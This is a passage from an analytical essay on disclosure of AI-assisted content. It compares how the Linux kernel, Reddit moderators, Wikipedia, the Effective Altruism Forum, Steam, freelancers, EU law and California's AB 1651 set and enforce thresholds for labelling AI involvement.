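The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the requirement altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected (Greg KH, 2026). He wanted to know when AI had helped with a patch because he would review it differently, but he did not care what the tag said or about statistics. If he suspected that someone had left out the tag, he could ask them, and if they lied, "that's on them". David Hildenbrand (2026) found the tag less helpful, because it did not show how the contributor had used AI, and a missing tag did not show that the contributor hadn't used it.

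The developers initially accepted Brauner's compromise, and by August the Linux kernel documentation asked only for "Assisted-by: LLM". One developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had meanwhile taught an AI agent to add a few words on what it had done, such as "design, codegen, tests". Those details would have addressed Hildenbrand's complaint, but the new rule did not require them.

In October 2026 the maintainers agreed to remove the tag requirement, a decision that Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) traces to an announcement on the mailing list. According to an LWN account quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but suggested putting this in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent record.

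This gives reviewers such as Kroah-Hartman the information they want when they need it. But it does not serve the purposes Corbet described, because developers will find it harder to trace code back to AI years later. LPAR's blogger objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a serious defect, and worries that unclear authorship could weaken the copyright that the kernel's open-source licence depends on.

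The kernel's experience shows that a community can revise its rules faster than a legislature usually would. Its developers found out within months that many contributors were ignoring the tag, debated its purpose, and kept the part that reviewers valued most. But the new arrangement relies on contributors to volunteer the information, and many had not done so even when a written rule required it.

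### Do written rules increase disclosure?

Nobody knows how many kernel patches involved AI, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) has the same limitation, but it compares two groups of projects with different disclosure policies. All eight scientific Python projects in the study ask contributors to disclose AI use, as do three of the 11 quantum computing projects. In the typical Python project, 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 carried a disclosure, compared with 0.43% in the typical quantum project.

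Asking may therefore help, although contributors in the two groups could also differ in how much they use AI. Even 4.56% looks low, since Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026. However, adoption by a project doesn't mean that AI helped with every pull request.

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich provide better evidence on mandates in a study that Hora and colleagues summarise. It covered 385 AI policies and found that disclosure and maintainers' engagement with contributors both increased after projects adopted a policy. Projects may adopt a policy just as AI use is growing, which would increase disclosure anyway. Still, the study is closer than Kraishan's to the comparison regulators need, and it suggests that written rules can strengthen a disclosure norm.

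A high disclosure rate doesn't necessarily mean that a community has a disclosure norm. In one of the scientific projects, half of all commits in 2026 carried a disclosure of AI help, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits, and the other contributors made only 38. That maintainer may feel strongly about openness or may have left a tool's default switched on.

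## How have other communities set their own rules?

Some groups have agreed on rules about AI and others haven't, partly because some can more easily see and control what their members do. Open-source maintainers can refuse a patch, and anyone can read their projects' histories. Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have similar powers over what appears on those sites. Freelancers and their clients mostly deal with each other in private, and few know what others in their trade do.

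### Counting rules on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators write and enforce each subreddit's rules, and the company has left most decisions about AI to them. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the published rules of public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They kept the English-language communities and used an AI model to find rules about AI, after refining its instructions until its answers closely matched a human reader's.

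Of the 227,737 subreddits that appeared in both collections, 1,348 had an AI rule in 2023 and 2,808 (1.2%) had one 16 months later. That share is low partly because most subreddits publish no rules at all. Among those with any rules in November 2024, 3.9% had one about AI. In the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

These figures leave out rules that moderators posted elsewhere, such as in a community's wiki, and do not cover the two years since. But they do show what kind of rule communities preferred. The table covers all 4,458 AI rules in the 2024 collection, and a rule can appear in more than one row.

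| What the rule does | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55.2% |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24.2% |
| Explicitly allows some AI content | 18.5% |
| Requires disclosure | 18.0% |
| Requires posts to be AI-made | 1.1% |

Software projects with AI policies made nearly the opposite choice. Far more of them require disclosure than ban AI code. One likely reason is that AI-written code can still work, whereas a photography forum wants photographs, and labeling a generated picture doesn't make it one. A universal disclosure rule might help such a forum enforce its ban, but could not replace it.

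AI rules were most common in communities that share images. Celebrity forums made up 18.3% of the subreddits with AI rules but only 3.9% of those whose rules did not mention AI. For art forums, the figures were 13.0% and 2.4%. When moderators gave a reason, they most often said AI content was low-quality, inauthentic or lazy. Only 3% of the rules mentioned ethics.

Emotional support forums rarely had AI rules, although one might expect their members to care a great deal about hearing from real people. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that communities tend to write a rule after members clash, and that people in support forums may already agree, in which case these forums may have an unwritten norm. But rules might also be rare there because hardly anyone had tried to post AI text, and a count of written rules can't show which explanation is right.

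### What moderators do about AI posts

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators, who together ran more than 100 subreddits, in the summer of 2023. The researchers looked for communities that restricted AI, so the interviews don't represent Reddit as a whole, but they do show how some of the rules came about.

At first, moderators often did not know what their members would accept. On r/museum, an art forum, moderators banned AI images after users objected. They then slowly let some back in, and other users protested. r/CryptoCurrency first allowed members to use AI for part of a post if they disclosed it. Some didn't disclose it, the quality of posts fell, and the community eventually voted for a ban.

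Moderators also disagreed about how much AI help was too much. One from r/AskHistorians would accept an answer that an expert had written in German and translated with ChatGPT, because the ideas would still be the expert's own. r/WritingPrompts, where people practise writing fiction, bans AI completely. Its moderator thought that someone who only types a prompt gets no practice, and was not persuaded by the argument that ChatGPT is just another writing tool.

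Moderators relied mainly on hunches to enforce the rules. Twelve of the 15 looked for telltale phrases or patterns in a post. Six checked the user's history for signs such as a sudden change in style, and four noticed when an answer didn't read like others on the forum. Six pasted posts into AI detectors, though one moderator who tested such a tool found it flagged every poem as AI-generated.

Enforcing these rules takes time. Anyone can post a long AI answer in seconds, but a moderator has to read all of it to judge it. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain difficult subjects simply, said the team might watch a suspected user for a while before acting, because it did not want to ban someone who had not used AI.

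Seven moderators said that AI posts had become less common after they introduced rules. Well-meaning users may well have stopped once they knew what the community wanted. But moderators can only count the AI posts they recognise, and an r/news moderator said "there has to be a lot that we're missing". Bans can also have drawbacks. Lloyd and colleagues cite research on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where a ban on AI was followed by fewer and worse questions and answers.

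### Wikipedia's long road to a ban

Wikipedia's volunteer editors make policy in public discussions, and a proposal usually needs broad agreement to pass. They began discussing chatbots in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence. In February 2023 editors suggested disclosure, and in March they considered tagging AI edits but decided this was impractical with the technology of the time. That October they overwhelmingly rejected a draft policy. In January 2024 they tried again and could not agree on any wording.

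Editors found it easier to agree on narrower problems. The first four dates in the table are when the discussion opened, and the last two are when the rule took effect.

| Date | What editors agreed |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Editors in charge of a discussion may disregard comments that AI obviously wrote |
| January 2025 | Articles should not use AI images to depict living people |
| April 2025 | Articles should not use most images made entirely by AI |
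| July 2025 | Administrators may quickly delete AI-written pages that nobody has checked |
| November 2025 | Editors should not use AI to write new articles from scratch |
| March 2026 | Editors may not use AI to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions |

Wikipedia's November guideline still described AI models as potentially useful tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder, and that more than 40 took part in the discussion that replaced it. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles*. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said that reports about AI had been overwhelming the people who handle them.

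The exceptions to Wikipedia's ban cover copyediting and translation. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the copyediting rule, which lets editors ask AI for basic corrections to their own writing if they review the corrections and the AI adds no content. Editors may also use AI to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough.

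Wikipedia took more than three years to get from the first discussion to a general rule, far longer than the Linux kernel's developers needed. The need for broad agreement slowed the process, and in 2023 many editors thought a ban was too harsh because AI saved them time. The delay had some benefit, since by 2026 editors had seen what AI text did to articles and could write exceptions for the uses they wanted to keep.

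Wikipedia has tightened enforcement in stages. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, but the 2025 rule lets an administrator skip it if, for example, the page still contains a chatbot's reply such as "Here is your article about". The March 2026 rule has no penalties of its own, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that editors who repeatedly misuse AI can be suspended or permanently banned, and can appeal. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has also warned people who paste in text with traces of a chatbot.

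Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content contains the most drastic measure. Once the community has established that someone has a history of using AI, other editors may undo a series of that person's changes without reviewing each one. This is allowed only if the person is blocked or mostly inactive and the changes match known AI edits in their timing and pattern. If that person is the only significant author of an article, an administrator can delete it if nobody objects within five days.

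Anyone can reverse a removal by checking the text against its sources, fixing any problems and taking responsibility for it. This moves the work of checking from the people who want to remove the text to the people who want to keep it. The rule resembles the EU's exception for public-interest text, which also depends on whether a person has reviewed the text and taken responsibility for it.

### A forum that stopped relying on authors

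The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Its moderators write the rules and invite comments from members. In their AI policy (EA Forum, 2026), they reject a ban because some writers find AI helpful and some readers don't mind it. They also reject leaving the matter to readers' votes, because an AI-written post can look thorough but contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas, and readers waste time on it before they find out.

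Their first policy therefore required disclosure at the top of any post that contained AI-written text. Authors had to disclose if they let AI redraft the post, but not if they used it for help with research, feedback or grammar.

Some members accepted disclosure but objected to putting it in the first line of an essay, which they thought should tell readers something about the subject. The moderator replied that disclosure was for readers, who shouldn't have to get halfway through a post before learning that AI wrote it. Another member worried that readers would prejudge posts with a notice, and that authors would avoid AI even where it would improve their work. The moderator admitted that part of the purpose was to discourage AI drafting slightly.

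One member objected that an author could repeat an AI system's mistaken research in their own words without having to disclose it, while an author who had carefully checked every AI-drafted sentence would need a notice. Another compared AI drafting to the common practice of senior researchers talking through their ideas and letting junior colleagues write them up.

A member who supported the rule answered that votes can sort good arguments from bad ones but don't show who wrote them. This member came to the forum to talk to people, and compared disclosure to the ingredients list on packaged food. Someone else replied that readers can inspect an essay, while shoppers can't inspect food in a sealed packet. The two sides wanted different things from the forum. Disclosure matters less to someone who wants good arguments than to someone who wants a conversation, and no evidence about the quality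 of AI writing would settle that difference.

On 3 July 2026 the moderators dropped the requirement. People had been disclosing when they had no need to, including some who had not used AI, and low-effort AI posts often began with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text. The site now scans every post with Pangram, an AI detector, and labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unlabelled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can see the likely label while drafting and can dispute it with the moderators. The site does not label comments but asks people to disclose AI use in them.

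A weakly enforced disclosure rule puts honest people at a disadvantage. Automatic labels avoid this because an honest author and a dishonest one who post the same text on the forum now get the same label.

However, authors have to trust the software, which the moderators call "remarkably accurate" without giving an error rate. It also detects only AI wording, so it doesn't catch mistaken AI research that an author has rewritten in their own words.

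### Steam, where one company decides

Valve sets the rules for Steam, its online shop for computer games. In 2023 it turned away some games with AI-made art because the developers could not show that they had the rights to it. In January 2024 it began to accept most AI content, provided developers declare it in a form before release. They must say what AI made during development. If AI also generates content during play, they must describe that content and explain how they will prevent it from being illegal. Valve reviews the answers and shows much of what they contain on the game's page. Players can report illegal content that a game generates.

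Valve narrowed its AI disclosure rule in January 2026 by clarifying that developers must declare AI content that players encounter, but not tools that only make their work more efficient. The change spares some developers the bad reviews that the label can attract.

Valve's policy is an institutional rule, which one company could introduce and revise much faster than Wikipedia's editors could agree on theirs. Developers and players can argue with Valve or take their business elsewhere, but they don't vote on the policy. Bandcamp, which sells music, has the same kind of power, but used it in January 2026 to ban music made wholly or substantially with AI.

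### Freelancers and their clients

Freelancers have no moderators and usually no shared rules. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how workers on freelance platforms disclose AI use. They interviewed 41 workers, surveyed another 100, and asked 145 clients similar questions. They also asked the clients for any AI policies they had, then showed a selection to 100 new workers and asked what each policy allowed.

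About 79% of the workers used AI, and 81% of the clients encouraged it for at least some tasks. They disagreed mainly about disclosure. Of the clients, 25.9% expected workers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of workers said they would. Disclosure was unnecessary according to 53.8% of workers and 40.7% of clients. The two groups overlap a good deal, and the clients had not necessarily hired these workers, so the figures don't show how often a particular pair disagreed. But they mean that many clients would expect a disclosure and not receive one.

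In the interviews, 16 of the 41 workers disclosed AI use only when a client asked, which was the most common approach. Nine disclosed it but stressed that they had used it only as a helper, and eight decided case by case. Five disclosed everything up front, and three avoided disclosure altogether.

Most of the workers who stayed silent thought of AI as ordinary office software that would be odd to announce, and did not mention fearing the client's reaction. Some took a short deadline and low pay as permission to use it. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could usually recognise AI work, and one interpreted a client's lack of comment as "a silent 'yes'". Clients were much less sure, rating their confidence in spotting AI at 3.11 out of 5 on average. Workers therefore thought clients already knew about the AI use they weren't disclosing, but many clients didn't.

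Workers also feared falling behind competitors who used AI or charged half as much. Few clients strongly objected to AI, so workers judged that the benefits of using it without saying so outweighed the small chance of losing a contract. The disclosure penalty may still have influenced workers who did not mention it, since it is easier to tell an interviewer that disclosure is pointless than to admit hiding something.

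Written policies were of limited help. Workers shown a ban, or a policy that allowed AI only for minor tasks, thought they could use more AI than the client intended. When a policy encouraged AI, they thought they could use less than the client intended. This was partly because workers and clients disagreed about which tasks were minor. Workers considered drafting an email minor, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Some policies were also confusing. A few clients wrote "no AI" but allowed AI for drafting, and others told workers to use "common sense".

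Clients who prohibited AI expected workers to disclose any use of it, but workers saw the ban as a reason to say nothing, because disclosure would prove their misconduct. Workers who had dealt with explicit AI policies before interpreted the new ones more accurately, so people can learn these rules with enough exposure.

### What freelancers lack

In Bicchieri's account, norms depend on people's beliefs about what others do and what others expect. Forum members can form both beliefs by reading the forum, where they see which posts carry a disclosure, which ones moderators remove and what other members complain about. Freelancers see only their own contracts, so two who would both be willing to disclose may never find out about each other. The study also shows that workers can badly misjudge what clients want.

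Repeated contact also gives people a reason to be open. Suppose a freelancer saves $30 on a job by hiding AI use, and the client finds out one time in ten. If the only penalty is a $100 refund, the expected loss is $10, so hiding it is profitable. If the client would also have offered another $500 of work, the expected loss rises to $60 and disclosure becomes the better choice. One worker Hwang and colleagues interviewed said that losing payment for a job "doesn't matter that much once you get your next contract". For the same reason, a forum member with years of posts and a good reputation has more to lose than someone who opened an account yesterday.

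To set its own rules, a community needs both a shared space for discussion and someone who can turn that discussion into a decision. In March 2023, a freelancer asked on the community forum of Upwork, a large freelance platform, what the company thought about using ChatGPT. People argued heatedly for nearly a year, until Upwork closed the thread. When Hwang and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, the company still had no general guideline on AI. Members of r/CryptoCurrency had a similar argument, but they could vote on proposals, and their moderators could enforce the result.

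Clients can enforce their own wishes, and workers believed that platforms would usually side with the client in a dispute. But each client's rule is private, so only the worker who gives a refund learns what that client wants, whereas a whole forum can learn from a removed post.

### Members wrongly accused

Communities with enforcers can punish the wrong people. In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. Wikipedia's arbitration committee dismissed the editor's complaint, and the foundation that runs the site rejected it without giving a reason. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, so it can't establish who was right, but it shows how hard it can be to clear one's name when authorship is in question.

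A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman that the mere possibility of AI posts led users to accuse each other of writing with AI, which the moderator considered uncivil. A community can therefore suffer from suspicion even if few of its members use AI.

The methods moderators use probably make some people more likely to face an accusation. Checks on account history and on whether a post sounds like the forum tend to pick out newcomers, who have little history and don't yet know how regulars write. People writing in a second language may draw suspicion because their writing seems too formal, or because it suddenly improves when a friend helps. Lloyd and colleagues cite evidence that people suspect some social groups of AI use more than others. Most of the moderators they interviewed trusted their own methods and seemed unaware of possible bias, although nobody has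 measured how often those methods fail.

Several communities have some safeguards against mistaken accusations. A moderator of r/changemyview, a debating forum, said the team always tries to talk to a suspected user before acting. Under Wikipedia's March 2026 rule, editors should not rely on writing style alone, but should consider the person's editing history and whether the text meets the site's standards. These safeguards take up volunteers' already scarce time, however, and the presumptive removal guideline weakens protection by letting editors undo changes they haven't reviewed. If a change that broke no rules is removed this way, there may be nobody to defend it, because its author is blocked or has mostly stopped editing.

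### People outside the community

Communities write rules for problems their members notice. On Reddit's celebrity forums, 77% of AI rules cover "fakes", which mostly means heavily edited photographs. Moderators often list these rules beside ones against blurry pictures or white borders. Their stated aim is to give fans genuine, good-quality images, though they may also protect the people in the pictures. A celebrity who finds a fake insulting has no more say in the rules than anyone else, and may not know the forum exists.

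Community members can consider outsiders' interests when they set rules. Wikipedia's editors specifically opposed AI images of living people, most of whom took no part in the discussion. One moderator of a creative subreddit cited a duty to artists whose work AI companies had used without permission. But these protections depend on members' goodwill, and outsiders can't insist on them.

Readers often have no say in these rules either. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, planned a two-week trial of AI-written article summaries on phones, but put the project on hold after editors strongly opposed it. The editors had good reason to worry about errors, but most people who use Wikipedia only read it. Without the trial, nobody learned whether those readers would have found the summaries helpful or shared the editors' concerns. Similarly, a company and its freelance copywriter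 can agree that AI use need not be disclosed, without involving the company's customers.

A community also has little power over outsiders who don't value their membership. Researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, and members were outraged when they found out. Moderators can ban such accounts, but a ban does little to deter people who don't plan to stay.

### Works that travel

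LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that shares many readers with the Effective Altruism Forum, asks authors to put AI-written text in labelled sections that readers can fold away. The Effective Altruism Forum gives the whole essay a single label, which needs no action from the author. Someone publishing the same essay on both sites therefore has to mark the AI passages only for LessWrong. The difference isn't large, and the moderator who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum's policy revised its comparison of the two approaches after hearing that they were more alike than first described. Still, marked sections show readers which passages AI wrote, while a single label shows at a glance how much of the essay it wrote.

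Communities' rules for images can contradict each other. On Reddit, one community forbids all AI content, another requires posters to identify AI art in the title and name the service they used, and a third accepts only AI images. Even if someone follows the second community's rule, the disclosure is lost when another user saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, because the title is part of the post and not the image file. The person reposting it may not know that AI made it. If it is reposted in the first community, moderators would have to rely on their hunches again, even though the original poster disclosed the use of AI.

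## Is AI involvement too ambiguous to regulate?

Moderators, editors and freelancers' clients disagree about how much AI help is too much, and some people conclude that legislators couldn't settle the question either. Kraishan's case against universal mandates rests partly on this ambiguity. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI involvement comes in many degrees and kinds.
2. A disclosure rule therefore needs a threshold, so that people know which involvement they must disclose.
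3. Outsiders usually can't check which side of the threshold a work falls on.
4. People who would lose by disclosing exploit this uncertainty.
5. Law alone therefore can't secure disclosure.

AI involvement can be ambiguous in several ways, each with a different remedy. Sometimes people know exactly what the AI did but disagree about whether it calls for disclosure. For example, two editors who watch a colleague accept forty suggestions from an AI tool may disagree about whether the article needs a notice. A clearer definition of what to disclose can reduce this kind of ambiguity.

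In other cases the rule is clear but the facts are hidden. If a magazine requires a notice on any article with an AI-written sentence, an editor can't tell from the text alone whether an article needs one. Only evidence of how the article was written, such as drafts or software records, can reduce this ambiguity.

Strategic ambiguity is deliberate vagueness about AI's role, such as writing "prepared with the help of modern tools" under an article that AI wrote. Better definitions and records make this harder, but people still have a motive to be vague as long as they lose trust or money by disclosing AI use.

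### One essay at five stages

Suppose a local historian writes a magazine essay arguing that the town should keep its old market hall. An AI tool might do any of the following:

- correct the spelling;
- smooth some clumsy sentences;
- rewrite the historian's draft in a livelier style and reorder the paragraphs, but keep the argument;
- draft the essay from the historian's notes, leaving the historian to edit it;
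- write the whole essay from a one-line request.

The table applies the wording of four rules to these versions. The first is the EU AI Act's requirement that toolmakers mark AI output. The next two are from the social media platform policies collected in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Medium, a publishing site, requires disclosure of AI-generated text but exempts help with grammar, spelling, outlines and fact-checking. Pixiv, a site for art and fiction, requires a label only if AI carried out "all or most of the production process". The fourth is AB 1651, a California law on exams for lawyers, which covers anything that AI generated "in whole or in part" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1651*, 2026). The platform rules and AB 1651 don't apply to magazine essays, but their wording shows how differently people set thresholds.

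| What the AI did | EU marking duty | Medium | Pixiv | AB 1651 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Smoothed sentences | No | Unclear | No | Probably |
| Rewrote and reordered | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drafted from notes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Wrote everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four rules cover an essay that AI wrote by itself, and none clearly covers spelling corrections. They differ most over drafts that AI has rewritten, and rewriting drafts may be one of the most common uses of these tools.

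The stages also leave out some kinds of help. Suppose the AI suggested the essay's whole argument but the historian wrote every sentence. Medium's exemption for outlines might cover this, although a reader who wants to know what the historian thinks would probably care more about the argument than about a few smoothed sentences. In a translation, by contrast, the AI chooses every word but the argument is still the historian's. The European Commission's guidelines exempt AI translations from marking but require a mark on AI summaries. The Commission's test is whether AI changed the meaning, so counting AI-written words can't replace it.

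Legislators could avoid deciding which middle stages count by requiring disclosure of any AI help. Suppose that out of 100 essays, 20 were written without AI, 50 were lightly corrected by AI, 20 were rewritten by AI and 10 were written entirely by AI. An any-use rule would put a notice on 80 essays, only 10 of which AI wrote. For a reader who saw the notice, the chance that AI wrote the whole essay would rise only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 8. If the rule covered only fully AI-written essays, readers would learn much more about those 10 but nothing about the 20 that AI rewrote. An any-use rule therefore makes it clearer what counts, but its notice is nearly uninformative. It also can't show whether the 20 writers who disclosed no AI are telling the truth.

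### What readers and writers expect

Legislators might instead base the threshold on what people already expect. Fang and colleagues studied these expectations by giving each of their 727 American participants one hypothetical case. Each case put the participant in the position of either the reader or the writer. The text was meant for evaluation (such as a job applicant's cover letter), learning (such as a tutorial) or entertainment (such as a story). The case also described how the writer had used AI:

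- whether the writer could have produced something comparable without it;
- how much effort the writer put in;
- how deliberately the writer steered the AI towards a planned result;
- how directly the AI's output went into the final text.

Each of these features was either high or low. Every case stated that nobody had explicitly forbidden AI, and participants answered yes or no when asked whether disclosure was necessary. The table shows the number by which a high level of each feature multiplied the odds of a "yes", calculated from the study's statistical model. Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", so multiplying even odds by 0.29 lowers the chance of a "yes" from 50% to about 22%.

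| Feature of the AI use | Effect on readers' odds | Effect on writers' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Writer could have managed without AI | × 0.47 | × 0.73 |
| Writer put in a lot of effort | × 0.95 | × 0.79 |
| Writer steered the AI deliberately | × 0.29 | × 1.36 |
| AI output went in with little editing | × 2.56 | × 2.27 |

Direct copying made disclosure seem more necessary to both readers and writers. The purpose of the text had no statistically significant effect, and neither did effort, which surprised the researchers. Readers thought disclosure much more necessary when the writer had let the AI take the lead, but writers did not. Writers may even have thought it slightly less necessary, though the study's margins of error mean this small effect could be due to chance.

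Fang and colleagues report that writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower than readers', a figure that applies to cases where all four features were low. Averaged across the other features, the model implies that writers' odds were about a fifth of readers' when the AI took the lead, but about the same as readers' when the writer steered it. Writers and readers therefore disagree mostly about the cases that readers most want to know about.

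Ambiguity is a problem for any rule that asks writers to decide whether AI's contribution was significant. Some will make honest mistakes. Fang and colleagues suggest that people tend to credit themselves with good results and so underestimate what the AI did. They also cite earlier research in which writers acknowledged AI help less often than help from another person. Other writers deliberately hide their AI use. Fang and colleagues cite another study in which students altered the tone and style of AI text before putting it in their assignments. A teacher who finds an undisclosed AI paragraph may not know whether the student misjudged the AI's contribution or hid it.

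The study also supports the claim that outsiders can't check compliance. Its participants knew how the writer had used AI because they read this in the case description. Real readers can't see how much the writer steered the AI, and only the writer can know whether they could have done the work without it. The researchers describe their own use of AI for the paper as having "high replaceability, high effortfulness, high intentionality, and low directness". A statement like this avoids the need for a single threshold, but readers have to trust that it is accurate.

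People's answers about hypothetical cases may not match what they do when their own reputation is at stake. Finding no effect of purpose is weak evidence that purpose never matters, since some participants mentioned it when explaining their answers. The cases also didn't include apologies or other personal messages, where AI help can change what the message shows about its sender.

### Thresholds on platforms

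Gao and colleagues studied 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 had explicit rules on AI content, but only nine defined AI-generated content or related terms, and the definitions conflicted. TikTok's included any image, video or audio that machine learning had "generated or modified", so a painting whose colours AI had adjusted would count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

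A platform can define AI content broadly and still require disclosure of only some of it. TikTok and five other platforms typically required disclosure only when AI content looked realistic. YouTube, one of the six, also exempted AI used for "production assistance", which could cover a lot of the work on a video. OnlyFans and Pixabay were the only platforms that required disclosure of all AI content.

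The thresholds differ partly because the platforms have different aims. Platforms concerned about deception based their thresholds on whether viewers could mistake the content for reality. Medium, Pixiv and the art site DeviantArt wanted to separate human work from machine work, so they based theirs on how much of the work AI had done. DeviantArt did not require disclosure if the artist had created the main focus of an image and AI had added only a "small, insignificant" part.

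An AI-generated dragon deceives nobody about whether dragons exist, so a video site's rule about realistic content need not cover it. But visitors to an art site may still want to know whether a person drew it. A single threshold for all platforms would either require labels that the video site's viewers don't need or deny the art site's visitors information they want. In an article from the University of Chicago, Gao argues for rules that fit AI's role on each platform instead of one policy for all.

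### Editing and human review in EU law

The EU's marking duty exempts "standard editing", meaning small changes to existing content that improve things like grammar, readability and format. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, removing red-eye, blurring a face or converting a black-and-white film to colour needs no mark, but replacing a face or changing someone's skin colour does.

These examples settle many cases, but the wording leaves gaps. Under the guidelines, a change goes beyond standard editing if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". But in their example of rewritten text that needs a mark, the style, structure *and* meaning have all changed. The historian's livelier essay has a new style and structure but the same argument, so it seems to need a mark under the general test, though the example leaves some doubt.

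Whether an edit creates a deepfake also depends on context. Using AI to remove a passer-by from the background of a picture usually changes too little to make it a deepfake. Under the guidelines, however, substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may affect whether people see it as authentic. The Commission often leaves such questions to a case-by-case assessment, which the company using AI has to make before any regulator becomes involved.

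The exception for AI text on matters of public interest depends on human review and editorial responsibility, not on how much AI contributed.

The Commission interprets this exception strictly. Reviewers must know the subject and check the substance of the text, including its facts. Correcting spelling is not enough, and neither is giving the article to a second AI system and then having an editor glance at it. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the article, the exception no longer applies. Under the guidelines, the responsible person or organisation should also be easy to identify and contact.

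This rule avoids having to work out which sentences of the historian's essay came from AI. If the magazine's editor checks the essay properly and the magazine takes responsibility for it, the magazine doesn't have to label it, even if AI drafted all of it. Readers can find out who is responsible, but they can't easily tell whether the editor checked the facts or simply clicked "approve". Regulators would therefore have to investigate how the essay was reviewed instead of how it was written. That is probably easier, because a publisher can keep notes of its checks and name the person who made them.

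### California's law on exam questions

California's AB 1651 takes nearly the opposite approach to human review. The bill followed a disastrous exam held in February 2025 by the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1651 (Dixon)* (2026), explains that a contractor had used AI to develop 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. Nobody had told the Committee of Bar Examiners, the state Supreme Court or the public.

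The governor signed AB 1651 on 22 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. It requires the State Bar to disclose the use of AI-generated content in an exam by posting a notice on its website 60 days before the exam, and to put a notice on the cover of study materials that contain such content. The State Bar must do so even if a person has reviewed or revised the content.

If AI drafts an exam question and three lawyers rewrite it, the State Bar must still disclose that it used AI. This rule is easier to apply than one that depends on how much the lawyers changed. But the statute sets no minimum for AI's share of the work and doesn't exempt editing, so it isn't clear whether a question counts as AI-generated "in part" if AI only corrected its grammar. The State Bar might disclose AI use for every exam to be safe. It also doesn't have to identify which questions involved AI, so a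 brief notice might look the same whether AI had drafted one question or all of them. The statute sets no penalty for failing to disclose.

The bill originally covered more material. The State Bar objected that it wouldn't know whether AI had helped to make material it had not created, so the bill's author, Diane Dixon, agreed to limit the duty to content developed by the State Bar or at its explicit direction. The State Bar can find out whether AI was used in that content, but some AI-written material from outside suppliers may now carry no notice.

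The EU's rule and California's differ because their drafters had different problems in mind. Readers of an article about a council decision mainly need it to be accurate and to know who is answerable for it, and a careful editor can provide both. The exam candidates also complained about secrecy, which later review couldn't fix. California uses both approaches. As *Disclose If Used* points out, another state law, AB 3030, requires a notice on AI-written clinical messages to patients but waives it if a licensed health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

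### Meta's misfiring label

In 2024, the threshold for applying Meta's "Made with AI" label didn't match the label's wording. Meta began putting the label on posts that May, according to its own account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. It soon found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators.

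Meta's system applied its "Made with AI" label when it found standard signals in an image file, and some retouching tools added these signals even for small adjustments. Tech Edition's *Meta updates labels for AI-generated images after photographers' complaints* describes tests by PetaPixel, a photography site, in which removing a speck with an AI tool in Photoshop was enough to trigger the label. Removing the same speck by hand would not have triggered it. The signal was accurate, since AI had altered the file, but viewers could easily take "Made with AI" to mean the whole picture was synthetic.

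In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Clicking the new label showed users the same information as before, according to Storyboard18's *Meta revises AI-generated image labels on its platforms after photographers issue complaints* (2024). The new wording was less misleading but less informative, because "AI info" could mean that AI had removed a speck or invented a scene.

Meta later made a more useful distinction between posts that AI had generated and posts that it had only edited. Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label* reports that the label would no longer appear directly on the edited posts. That solved the photographers' problem but also made the label harder to find on pictures edited to deceive people.

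The EU guidelines now exempt the removal of dust spots caused by a dirty lens. That exemption is sensible, but a platform can apply it automatically only if the file records what kind of edit AI made. If the file recorded only that AI was involved, platforms would repeat Meta's mistake of labeling real photos with minor edits "Made with AI."

### Can the law live with vague words?

Courts often apply rules that have no exact threshold. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, although no statute could list every careless act. Judges gradually clarify what the rule requires as they decide particular cases. Disclosure law could develop in the same way.

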